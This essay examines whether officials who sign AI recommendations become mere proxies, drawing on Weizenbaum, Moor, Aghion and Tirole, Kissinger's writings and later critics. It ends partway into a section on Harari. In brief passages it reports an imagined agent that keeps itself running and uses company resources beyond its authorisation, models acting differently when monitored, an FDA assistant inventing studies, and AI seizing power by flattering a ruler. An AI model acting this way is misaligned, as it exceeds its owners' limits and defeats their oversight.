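# Delegating judgement to AI systems: do human decision-makers become proxies?

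## What does it mean to delegate judgement, and when is a decision-maker only a proxy?

Delegating judgement to an AI system means letting software settle a question that a person has the right to settle. This rarely looks like a handover. The software analyses the file, narrows the options and recommends one, and a person with formal authority approves the recommendation and is liable if it turns out badly. Hospitals, banks, welfare agencies, employers and armed forces all work this way to some extent. The concern is that the system may in effect decide while the person keeps only the title and the signature, despite the usual reassurance that a human makes the final decision. Whether that happens in a given office is partly an empirical question, but answering it first requires a definition of what counts as deciding.

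In a hypothetical seven-hour day, a benefits officer approves 400 AI recommendations to grant or refuse claims, which leaves her 63 seconds for each. The system is right 95% of the time, so about 20 of the recommendations are wrong, but nothing on her screen shows which ones. Her name goes on all 400 and she certainly authorises them, but it is less clear that she decides the claims herself.

### Calculation and judgement

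Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, gave his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* the subtitle "From Judgment to Calculation". Calculation reaches an answer by applying rules. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's view that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, since its decision is a logical process with only one possible outcome. Just Tech's summary of the book also contrasts deciding, which can be programmed, with choosing, which draws on judgement and involves things like emotion that are hard to quantify. Weizenbaum granted that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that, since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom.

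The claim about a single possible outcome does not fit current language models, which can give different answers to the same question. The objection about bases does not depend on that claim.

Weizenbaum took some of this from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) traces the debt to her remark that the American policymakers of the Vietnam years "did not judge; they calculated". People can therefore stop exercising judgement even in an office without computers, and the distinction between judging and calculating depends more on how a question is settled than on who or what settles it.

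Weizenbaum had called computers outsiders to human affairs. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, since a physician from elsewhere may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone in it. Moor thought we should test how well a computer decides a given kind of case. His distinction between clear and fuzzy standards is more useful here. A bet on a horse has a clear standard because the horse either wins or loses, and after enough races the bettor has a record. Grading has a fuzzy standard because there is no tally of a professor's correct and incorrect grades, so anyone who wants to assess the professor has to look at the reasons for the grades.

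Judgement is deciding what matters in a case and what to do about it where no agreed rule settles the answer. Checking whether a claimant's income falls below a threshold is calculation, but deciding whether a woman who has moved in with her sick sister still counts as a separate household may well be judgement. People may disagree about the right answers in cases of the second kind, so a real office could not have an accuracy figure as clear-cut as the invented system's 95%. The definition leaves open whether a machine can exercise judgement. If Weizenbaum was right, a machine can only substitute calculation for judgement, but either way the institution has handed the question over to the machine.

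### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Often one person has the formal authority and another has the real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

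The two economists attribute most of the gap between formal and real authority to information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she will probably pick something worse by intervening, so she approves. Her approval is a sensible response to her ignorance, which they model formally, and it gives the subordinate real authority without any formal authority. They had in mind human subordinates with careers and preferences of their own, but the imbalance of information doesn't depend on those traits and can arise just as well when the better-informed party is a piece of software.

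A proxy is a person who holds formal authority over a decision that an AI system in effect makes. This reverses the ordinary sense of the word, in which a proxy exercises someone else's right, as when casting a shareholder's vote. Here the benefits officer has the right to decide and lends it to a system that has no such right. Moor distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a trick. In the broad sense, it includes investigating the possibilities and weighing them up. A proxy decides only in the narrow sense, while the system investigates and weighs the possibilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides the process further into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Officially, the benefits system only predicts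 and recommends, but if the officer adds nothing at the decision stage, the recommendation is already the decision.

"The system decides" is partly shorthand, because people chose the data and set the thresholds, and some of the real authority may lie with them. Moor also described a case in which managers make the decision themselves and attribute it to a computer. A company announces that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the least senior fifth of the staff.

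Delegation is not wrong in itself. Nobody expects a president to decide every matter that goes out under the president's authority. The problem arises when an institution presents a signature to claimants, patients or courts as a check, but the control is only nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but does not change outcomes when it should. An officer who reads a file properly and agrees with the system has still made a decision, even though the outcome is the same. Her override rate, the share of recommendations that she rejects or changes, therefore cannot show by itself whether her control is nominal.

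### What a real decision requires

To really make a decision, a person needs the power to refuse, enough time and information, an understanding of its grounds, and knowledge of the alternatives. A person can lack any of these and still be the one who signs the decision.

A decision-maker must be able to reject a system's recommendation in practice as well as on the screen. Suppose a claims officer can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify a rejection in writing, and her manager counts the files she clears each day. She can still refuse, but doing so makes her look less productive, while the system's errors have no immediate consequences for her. Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions which humans cannot override. He argued that if accidents soared whenever people overrode self-driving cars, there would be a good moral case for removing the override.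 His argument supports openly removing the person from the decision, but not keeping her there with an override she cannot use in practice.

The most visible problem in the invented office is that the officer has too little time. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, which is a plausible assumption, she can read 42 files in seven hours. Picked at random, those 42 would contain about two of the day's 20 errors, and the other 358 files would get no attention. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and write that an overloaded superior "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". They also mention that external examiners of a thesis usually have to accept it if they get involved only once it is finished. So it matters when a person enters the process, as well as how much time she has. The officer comes in at the end, after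 the system has summarised a claimant's circumstances, and she may see only the summary.

Programs also differ in whether anyone can state the grounds for their results. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasts Mathlab, an applied mathematics program, with many of the programs that governments and armed forces relied on. Mathlab rested on explicit theory, so a user who thought a result wrong was, programming errors aside, disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics and could argue the point. The other programs rested on no theory that anyone could state, because programmers had patched them together until they worked. Weizenbaum's 1976 book, in a passage that Eurozine quotes, adds that most of the original programmers have usually left by the time such a system comes into use, so no one person or small team still understands it.

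Not all programs are opaque in this way. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics, used more than 200 rules and could display its reasoning for a recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its therapy recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, but Moor pointed out that a physician could check its reasoning about a particular patient without knowing its overall record. He also complained that Weizenbaum never made clear whether "bases" meant a program's internal workings or the justifications it could provide. The officer probably doesn't need to know the internal workings, but she does need a justification she can assess, especially in the household cases, where no record of right and wrong answers can substitute for reasons. A code on her screen reading "household composition inconsistent" lets her tell the claimant why the claim failed, but doesn't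 let her judge whether the reason was good.

The last requirement is the easiest to miss, because the person still feels free when it is not met. In Aghion and Tirole's setting, the party without formal authority chooses which of his findings to pass on. This power to influence a decision by choosing which options the decider sees is called agenda control. Weizenbaum made much the same point in 1972: "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers." *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies it to present systems, in which need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone has made a choice. The benefits officer can choose "grant" or "refuse", but she is not shown the options of making a partial award or telephoning for the missing document. Doubling her time would not help much, because she would still be choosing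 between the same two options.

### In, on and over the loop

Official documents usually describe human control in different terms, by the person's position relative to a "loop". Human Rights Watch set out an influential version in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the report as saying that a weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without human input. "Over the loop" has no agreed definition, but it generally refers to someone who sets a system's goals and limits and reviews its results in bulk.

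What separates the positions is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Position | If the person does nothing | In the invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The decision does not take effect | The officer, who must approve each recommendation |
| On the loop | The decision goes ahead | A supervisor who watches an automatic system and can stop a claim |
| Over the loop | The decision goes ahead, and the person may never see the case | A director who sets the rules and reads the monthly totals |

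The scheme describes a person's place in the process but not whether the person has any effect there. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace some of the confusion to the metaphor of the loop. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit that takes in information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to act. A reviewer can be in the loop only in the everyday sense but be recorded as part of the control circuit. Wilson and colleagues prefer to ask what people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect.

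Human Rights Watch had already accounted for part of this problem by classing some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited. The same reasoning applies to systems with a human in the loop. The benefits officer is in the loop 400 times a day, but a supervisor who spots a bad batch and halts the whole system may have more real authority than she does.

### Seizure of power and missing blame

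The proxy concern is easy to confuse with the worry that an AI system might take power, as in the science fiction Moor mentioned in 1979, where computers seize control and people become their slaves. That scenario requires a system that acts against the wishes of the people who run it, whereas the proxy concern arises even when the software works as its owners intend. In the benefits office, the agency bought the software, the managers set the workload, and the officer clicks "approve". Control still passes to the software because, as Moor put it, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

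The other worry is that nobody will be answerable for what a machine does. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) describes an earlier report on the obstacles, in criminal and civil law, to holding anyone accountable for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon. Weizenbaum, in a 1972 passage quoted by Berry, also feared that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", people lose any basis for challenging it. In the benefits office, by contrast, every file has an officer's name on it. When a claimant appeals against a wrong refusal, the agency can blame the officer, even though no person decided the claim and nobody could reasonably expect her to have caught the mistake in 63 seconds. An agency could instead abolish the approval step and publicly accept liability for whatever the system does, which would make it answerable without using anyone as a proxy.

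## What did Kissinger argue?

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023), US national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, wrote about artificial intelligence in the last years of his life. He feared that people would come to accept machine conclusions that nobody could explain, and would lose the ability to reach their own. This is close to the concern that decision-makers are becoming proxies, but he never set out the argument in steps. It is spread across an essay he wrote alone in 2018 and later books, essays and interviews, many of them joint work with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. The joint works are generally more hopeful than the first essay, and it isn't always clear whose view a passage expresses.

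### The 2018 essay

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Kissinger, who had no technical training, wrote that he almost skipped the conference session that first interested him in AI. The speaker described a program that had learned Go, a board game more complex than chess, by playing countless games against itself. Within months, a program called AlphaGo was beating the world's best players. Kissinger wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

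Kissinger had three main concerns. First, AI might produce results that nobody intended, because it lacks the context behind people's instructions. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like a friendly 19-year-old girl, whose replies became racist and sexist. Second, AI might achieve what people intended but change how they think and what they value. Go players had wanted to win but also to learn strategies for other parts of life, and Kissinger believed that a program with no purpose except winning had changed the nature of the game. Third, AI might reach the intended goal without being able to explain its conclusions.

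Anyone who read Tay's messages could see that it had failed, so people were unlikely to defer to it much. Unexplained conclusions are a bigger problem for the person who has to sign them, because she may have no way to tell a good one from a bad one.

Kissinger came closest to the concern that people become proxies for AI in a passage about games. AI would probably win any game that people gave it, he wrote, but for human purposes "the games are not only about winning; they are about thinking". If people mistook AI's computation for thought, and either imitated it or ended up "merely accepting the results", they risked losing the capacity at the core of human cognition. His example was AlphaZero, a program that in a few hours of self-play reached a level of chess that had taken people 1,500 years to achieve. AlphaZero shows how fast a program can improve, but the essay gives no evidence that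 people who rely on such programs think less.

Kissinger believed that political leaders were already struggling to reflect. The internet had made it possible to target small groups through their particular grievances, and pressure from all these groups left leaders no time to think about context. A leader in that position seems more likely to accept a ready-made answer from a machine, although Kissinger did not make this connection himself.

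Kissinger used "the Enlightenment" to mean the age in which individual reason and science took over from religious faith, helped by the printing press. The philosopher Yuk Hui replied in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019) that it has not ended. Hui argued that modern technology embodies Enlightenment rationality and spread it around the world, so faster technology continues the Enlightenment in another form. He also objected that Kissinger ignored its political side, including technology's role in European colonisation.

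Hui and Kissinger mean partly different things by the Enlightenment. Hui means a form of rationality carried by technology, whereas Kissinger is mostly worried about whether individuals still reason for themselves. The lawyer Marc Rotenberg brings in the second meaning in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Kissinger's next book on AI, when he quotes Immanuel Kant's motto for the Enlightenment: have the courage to use your own understanding. An office that uses advanced software could therefore continue the Enlightenment in Hui's sense even if its staff had stopped reasoning for themselves.

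### Does AI choose its own ends?

Kissinger's claim in the 2018 essay that AI "establishes its own objectives" is wrong as stated. He wrote that automation deals with means, whereas AI deals with ends. The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026) makes the usual objection that optimisation requires a target, which the machine does not select. A navigation program finds the quickest way to a place that somebody else chose. Similarly, AlphaGo's designers gave it the goal of winning, and it worked out how to win. Kissinger's own essay supports the objection. He wrote that AI has only one purpose in Go, and two of his three concerns are about systems that achieve the goals people intended.

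AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, weaken the objection somewhat. Schmidt, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025), imagines a business owner who leaves an agent running overnight to optimise a supply chain. The agent reasons that it must keep running and needs more computing power, and by dawn it has used company resources far beyond its authorisation. The owner chose the final goal but not the intermediate ones. Schmidt also mentions research, some of it OpenAI's own, in which models behaved differently under monitoring than when oversight seemed to have ended. If training can leave a model with goals that its developers never specified, it is no longer quite true that someone else selects the target.

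An unplanned aim is not the same as a considered choice of ends, and the 2018 essay seems to suggest the latter. Kissinger was also early, since Schmidt in 2021 still expected computers to set more and more of their own agenda over the next 15 years, according to The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, an article about the same book that Rotenberg reviewed.

A system can take over a decision without choosing any ultimate goal. The benefits agency in the earlier example decided to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones, but the software in effect decides who counts as a separate household. A human goal may also be one that nobody now in charge chose. As the column in The Philippine Star points out, when an organisation stops examining its objectives, they become defaults such as growth and speed, which nobody questions because nobody selected them.

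### *The Age of AI* and the fear of looking negligent

Kissinger and Schmidt wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT. The three had already published a joint essay in The Atlantic that, according to HealthExec, was about how AI would affect human perception, cognition and interaction.

The book gives a reason for deference that the 2018 essay lacked. According to a passage quoted in The Nation, once AI outperforms people at a task, "failing to apply that AI, at least as an adjunct to human efforts" may increasingly appear "perverse or even negligent". If a doctor overrules a system with a better record than hers and the patient dies, she will have to explain why. If she follows the system and the patient dies, she can point to its record. She still has the right to overrule it, but she risks her career each time, so she may stop doing so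 even when she has good reason to doubt the system.

Rotenberg sees the passage as a sign of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course and people can only adapt to it. He leaves out the words about an adjunct, so his quotation reads more like a demand to hand the task over. The full sentence is a prediction of how a refusal will look, and it leaves room for AI that works alongside a person. But that qualification gives little protection, because the software in the benefits office is also officially an adjunct.

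His main complaint is that the book abandoned the 2018 warning. He cites Kissinger's line that AI will make faster and bigger mistakes than humans do, and finds nothing like it in the book. He also objects that the book expects people to accept being refused credit without explanation or losing a job interview. The Nation's writer mostly agreed, although he noticed Kissinger's gloom in places. But the political scientist Joseph Nye wrote in Project Syndicate that the book did warn that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason.

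These reviewers seem to have had different warnings in mind. If Rotenberg is right, the warning about fast and large mistakes disappeared. The warning about human reason remained but became milder, with more emphasis on how societies could reconcile the change with their values than on the danger of losing the capacity to think.

Kissinger himself still worried about the lack of explanations. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt praised halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by using AI to search 100 million compounds. Kissinger interrupted, "But they didn't know why." He said the researchers knew that the drug worked but could not have constructed it without the AI.

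Halicin is a poor guide to political decisions, however. Researchers can test whether a drug kills bacteria without understanding why it does, and anyone can see who has won a game of Go. Both have clear standards, in Moor's terms. A foreign minister who receives an unexplained recommendation to reject a treaty has no such test, because if she rejects it, nobody will see what would have happened had she signed. Kissinger's examples of machine superiority therefore come from fields where people can most easily do without an explanation. His fears were largely about statecraft, where he had no comparable record of machine success to cite.

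The Nation's writer made a related objection, that when AI masters chess or Go, we may learn more about those games than about AI. He also mocked the silly answers of GPT-3, the leading language model in the book. That criticism is now dated, since by Schmidt's account OpenAI's o1 models were already handling graduate-level science questions in 2024. A concern The Nation quotes from the computer scientist Jonathan Bennett has held up better: he thought the real danger was that people would become convinced of AI's superhuman powers and give it reasoning tasks it could not perform. On this view, a minister could become the proxy of a system with worse judgement than her own, as long as she and her colleagues believed its judgement was better.

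Newsweek printed an excerpt from the book's discussion of war as *Machines Don't Blink* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021). According to Newsweek's introduction, the three conclude that humans remain essential. But Schmidt conceded at the Council on Foreign Relations that an active cyberwar might leave no time for a human decision. In 2023, Kissinger told CBS that AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations" (Fortune, 2023).

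Kissinger did not want to keep AI out of government. In 2019, in remarks that The Sociable quoted, he said he expected algorithms to become a standard part of decision-making and added that "the decision makers have to think through the limits of it". He suggested using war games to measure how reliable the systems were. Most of his other proposals, such as a presidential commission and talks with China, were for governments and companies to carry out, and would have done little to help an official who had no time to examine a recommendation.

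### Knowledge without understanding

In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argued that generative AI opens a gap between human knowledge and human understanding. The two had advanced together in Enlightenment science, because a scientist who established that something was true was usually also working out why. They wrote that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding" (quoted in Berkowitz, *The New Human-Machine World*, 2023).

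For example, suppose a finance ministry's software has accurately forecast the effects of the last 30 tax changes. The ministry has good reason to believe the next forecast. But if nobody there understands what the forecasts depend on, nobody can tell when conditions have changed too much for that record to be a guide. The minister could follow the software safely for years and have no warning before the first bad mistake.

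Roger Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, concluded that people would be at the mercy of systems they cannot understand. The essay is less bleak. It argued that AI combined with human reason could discover more than human reason alone, and complained that no political or philosophical leadership had yet formed to guide the relationship between people and AI.

They also returned to the loss of the ability to think. Gizmodo's *Human brains could atrophy into useless meat mush* reports their fear that children who learn with ChatGPT and later become leaders will be unable to distinguish between "what they intuit and what they absorb mechanically". This would be harder to detect than the benefits officer's situation, because she knows that the recommendation came from the software. A leader who had absorbed a system's answers from childhood might take them for her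 own judgement and see no reason to check them. Their fear was speculative, since ChatGPT had been public for only about three months and no child had grown up with it.

### *Genesis* and the machine as ruler

Kissinger's last book, *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), has chapters on politics, security and strategy. Craig Mundie had been Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. The title page also credits Eleanor Runde. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book opens with a tribute to Kissinger, who died about a year before publication, as someone who had "closely mentored" his two collaborators. It's fair to treat the book as a statement of his concerns, but riskier to attribute a particular sentence to him.

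The book considers whether people might let AI govern them as a philosopher-king, an absolute ruler who rules well because he is wise. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how Schmidt worked through the idea. He thought an AI system should eventually be able to follow reasoning better than people can, and so could be given a constitution to apply, but somebody would still have to write it. Societies also depend on compromises and tolerate some mistakes, and he thought people would revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do. He said he preferred democracy.

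His question about who writes the constitution also applies to more ordinary systems. Kissinger told TIME that, before he took up AI, he had thought it extremely dangerous for one company to supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible. The people running such a company would be using software to control the agenda. Coleman (2025), in a review of *Genesis*, also stresses the book's warnings about power concentrated in corporations and autocratic states. A head of government who follows an AI adviser may therefore be giving up real authority to the company that built it.

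A machine would not need the title of king to rule. *Genesis* retells the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which the Aztec emperor met the newcomers, took their advice and became their hostage before they took over. The story illustrates the proxy concern better than the philosopher-king does, because the emperor kept his throne for a while after losing control. The obvious weakness of the comparison with AI is that the conquistadors arrived with their own plans, whereas an AI adviser may do no more than its owners ask.

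Schmidt also worried that people might make a religion of a superior intelligence, and Kissinger had said in 2021 that they might interpret its unexplained results in a religious or mystical way. Both described authority that people accept without reasons. A reader's *Book review* on the online forum LessWrong found *Genesis* frustratingly abstract and vague on such points. In one passage quoted in the review, *Genesis* asks whether intelligences that work at superhuman speed would confound our ability to judge them and lead us further "into a cycle of passivity", but it does not explain there how the cycle would work.

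Kissinger's last book is more definite about the limits of supervision. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it argues that in the long run "we cannot count on tactical human control" and that it would be equally unwise to assume machines will tame themselves. If "tactical" means control over individual decisions, which is the natural reading, then the book rejects human sign-off as a lasting safeguard. It treats aligning machines with human values beforehand as more promising.

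A companion essay appeared in Foreign Affairs at about the same time, and Vandenbroeck reposts it as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt suggest in it that countries should still have some stability while the main actors are human, even if AI informs and advises them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 essay, because an adviser whose conclusions nobody can assess may already be the main actor in practice. The three expect each government to suspect that its rivals are ahead, and say this pressure may lead it to put speed and secrecy before safety. They add that people may accept a machine as an impartial third party in a security dispute, much as a divorcing couple accept a mediator. They admit that people might then struggle to recognise that they had ceded too much power.

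### Who called leaders "proxies"?

The word "proxy" appears in Kissinger's 2024 essay but not in his 2018 one. In the 2024 essay, he and his co-authors write that "AI could remove humans as a proxy in warfare entirely", which would make war less deadly. The proxies here are people who fight on behalf of a state and whom AI would replace, not leaders who keep their offices while AI decides.

One phrase in the same essay comes closer. The essay suggests that a losing side will surrender when its "shield of silicon" can no longer save its technological assets "and finally its human deputies". Grammatically, the deputies belong to the shield, so people would be acting for the machines. The wording may just be loose, and the essay does not develop the idea.

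Other people's summaries can make Kissinger's argument sound more explicit than it is. Harris (2023), in *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II*, reports that Kissinger expected human input to become negligible once computers determine and carry out strategy. Leaders would then be proxies, but this is a paraphrase and does not use the word. It is unclear who first called human leaders "proxies", and these texts give no grounds for attributing that usage to Kissinger.

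### The argument in premises

Kissinger's works can support the following argument, though he never put it in this form.

1. AI systems will outperform people at many of the tasks that go into important decisions. (Empirical)
2. The people responsible for those decisions will often be unable to find out why a system recommends what it does. (Empirical)
3. Fear of looking negligent, rivalry and lack of time will lead them to accept its recommendations anyway. (Empirical)
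4. People who keep doing this will lose the ability to judge for themselves. (Empirical)
5. Someone who can neither assess a recommendation nor afford to refuse it lacks real authority over the decision, whatever office she holds. (Conceptual)
6. It is bad for people to lose real authority over important decisions, even when the decisions improve. (Evaluative)

If all six premises are true, leaders will tend to keep their offices while AI systems in effect make the decisions, and something valuable will be lost. The first, second and fourth premises come from the 2018 essay. The third combines the 2021 passage on negligence with the rivalry described in 2024. Kissinger never states the fifth, but it follows fairly directly from the distinction between formal and real authority.

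Kissinger returned most often to the fourth premise, but his conclusion doesn't need it. A minister who cannot assess a recommendation and dares not refuse it is a proxy even if her own judgement hasn't declined. The premise does affect whether a government can reverse its dependence on a system. If its officials have kept their skills, it can switch the system off and go back to deciding, but otherwise it may have nobody left who can do the work. Kissinger gave almost no evidence for this premise or for the third. Both are about how people behave at work when a system advises them, which victories at Go cannot settle.

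The sixth premise would remain controversial even if researchers confirmed all the others, because someone who cares only about results could welcome the change. In 2018, Kissinger answered that thinking has value apart from winning. The Foreign Affairs essay adds that human subjectivity is essential to the responsible exercise of force, but its authors waver, first hoping that AI will find solutions to conflict that people have missed, then warning that it would be "crushing to human pride" to learn that such solutions had always existed. Injured pride would be a poor reason to refuse a machine's help if it could prevent a war.

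## What have later writers on governance and leadership added?

Kissinger wrote mostly about statesmen and humanity as a whole, and said little about the organisations in between. Later writers have filled some of that gap. Two law professors argue that AI wears down the institutions in which people learn to judge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a ruler can become the puppet of whoever informs him, and several writers on management ask what an executive's approval is worth if she does not understand what she is approving. These writers explain better than Kissinger did how someone might become a proxy, but most of their evidence is thin.

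### Institutions that stop teaching people to judge

The most sweeping claim comes from Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025), who both teach law at Boston University. Their paper *How AI Destroys Institutions*, published in the UC Law Journal in 2026, calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, not an organisation such as a particular hospital or court. Their definition of "AI" covers language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as content moderation. They think AI damages institutions even when people use it as its designers intended, not only when bad people misuse it.

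The first kind of damage is to expertise. When a system seems good enough to replace human judgement, an organisation faces financial pressure to use it. Employees who no longer do the work lose their skill and have less to teach their successors. Suppose the benefits officer from the earlier example spent ten years reading files before the software arrived. She may still notice when a recommendation looks odd, but her successor, who has only ever approved recommendations, probably won't. Her retirement could therefore make the agency's human check nominal, even if the procedure stays the same.

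Hartzog and Silbey have little evidence that this is happening. They cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. But people can put in less effort without becoming less able, and a survey of current habits cannot show what happens to a profession over 20 years. The two law professors describe this research as at an early stage.

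They also argue that an institution loses whether the AI is right or wrong, because staff become less skilled and less valued when it is right and have to spend time finding and repairing its mistakes when it is wrong. Both harms are plausible, but the argument doesn't consider how large they are or what the institution gains from using the AI. One could make a similar case against hiring a brilliant colleague, who would also leave the others with less practice when she was right and more work when she was wrong.

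The second kind of damage, to decision-making, bears most directly on proxies. Hartzog and Silbey say that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points at which people would have stopped to reflect or object. Their example is a health insurer's filter that selects which medical bills to pay. The software contains somebody's moral choice about who should get treatment, but the patient learns only that her costs have gone up. The insurer's staff may know no more than she does, so they cannot argue about the rule or notice that it no longer suits the cases in front of them. Much of the real authority has moved to the developers, who may know more about code than about medicine.

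They also imagine a judge who passes a much longer sentence than the prosecutor requested. She explains that her AI system avoids bias and balances the aims of punishment reliably, though nobody can know how. This judge is fully a proxy, because she has given a reason for trusting the system but none for the sentence. On appeal, the defendant can challenge only the software's reputation.

This adds the role of disagreement to Kissinger's account. He pictured a leader alone with an unexplained answer, whereas in most organisations a decision passes through several people who could object to it. Hartzog and Silbey mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false, as well as whistleblowers and the many employees who contradict a superior at some risk to their careers. An AI system has no career to risk, and Hartzog and Silbey think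 its objections would carry no weight. If an agency replaces five caseworkers with software and keeps one officer to sign off on decisions, it loses five people who might have told that officer she was making a mistake.

Their claims that AI only looks backwards and rarely produces an original idea are less secure, because better models could disprove them. The point about objections would still hold, since even a very inventive system could leave the staff with no occasion to disagree.

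The third claim is that AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult software instead of each other get less practice at handling disagreement, and software that flatters its users makes this worse. The main figures come from a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received some from a colleague, 54% thought the colleague less creative, 50% less capable and 42% less trustworthy. This shows that people resent being sent bad work, but not that they talk to each other less, and a careless report written without AI might have had the same effect.

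Their cases from government prove something slightly different. The main one is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. DOGE set out to shrink the agencies, so it is an example of people using AI to attack institutions, which Hartzog and Silbey say is not their argument. A better example for them is Elsa, an AI assistant at the US Food and Drug Administration that reportedly invents studies, because nobody there was trying to ruin drug approval. However, employees noticed the invented studies, which suggests that they were still using their own expertise.

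Hartzog and Silbey's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that AI damages institutions to the claim that it destroys them. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom they quote, think that bureaucracies can use AI legitimately if they keep clear human lines of accountability, ensure staff can verify the system's work, and don't use it where it would harm their legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that money and haste will corrupt such safeguards, and that it would take superhuman willpower for everyone to resist the shortcuts indefinitely. But on their own account, institutions spare people from relying on willpower. A newspaper, for example, employs fact-checkers and prints corrections rather than trusting each reporter to resist inventing quotations. Hartzog and Silbey would need to explain why institutions that restrain so many other temptations must fail to restrain this one.

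One of their footnotes describes a success. Commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools trained students to use them. Universities responded by building free public databases and helping others do the same. This was a much easier problem than AI, but it shows institutions refusing to accept a technology on the seller's terms.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, made a different objection in January 2026. According to his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Hartzog and Silbey never state what they are comparing AI with, but seem to be comparing it with institutions as they ought to work. They do admit that real institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. Perlman argues that for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help.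 The choice of comparison also matters for the benefits office. If officers had 63 seconds per file and followed a crude checklist before the software was introduced, it did not take away much judgement.

Perlman's reply is also a small test case. He disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text", although he had thought of nearly all the points himself. If so, he delegated only the wording and should not be called a proxy. But readers could not have known that from the finished text, and the law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers in Jotwell (2026), jokingly puts Perlman's name in quotation marks.

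Horwitz suggests the two sides differ over how to treat risk. Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits for each application, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as applying a precautionary principle, because they think the loss would be catastrophic and irreversible. That reading makes their paper more defensible, but it also requires them to show that the loss would be irreversible, and they mostly assert this.

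Horwitz thinks AI is speeding up a decline that was already under way. He cites a revolt at The New York Times in 2020, which did not involve AI, when reporters demanded a say over the opinion pages, a separate department. He thinks the opinion editor should have told them to mind their own business, and the publisher should have backed the editor instead of giving in. If Horwitz is right about leaders in general, some may be glad of a system that makes unpopular decisions for them, and removing it would not give them the courage to decide. Hartzog and Silbey concede part of this, since they do not claim that removing AI would repair an institution.

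In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI critic Gary Marcus admired the paper but wanted the word "generative" in its title, reasoning that the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI. He is right that it doesn't apply to every possible AI, but "generative" would be too narrow, because the insurer's filter does not need to generate anything to hide a rule from the people who apply it.

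### The ruler and his informant

Hartzog and Silbey fear an office in which nobody objects any more, whereas Harari is interested in dictators, whom hardly anyone dared to contradict in the first place. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that dictators are more vulnerable to an AI takeover than democracies, where science fiction tends to set such stories. In a passage that Newwz Space reposts, he writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is "by ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

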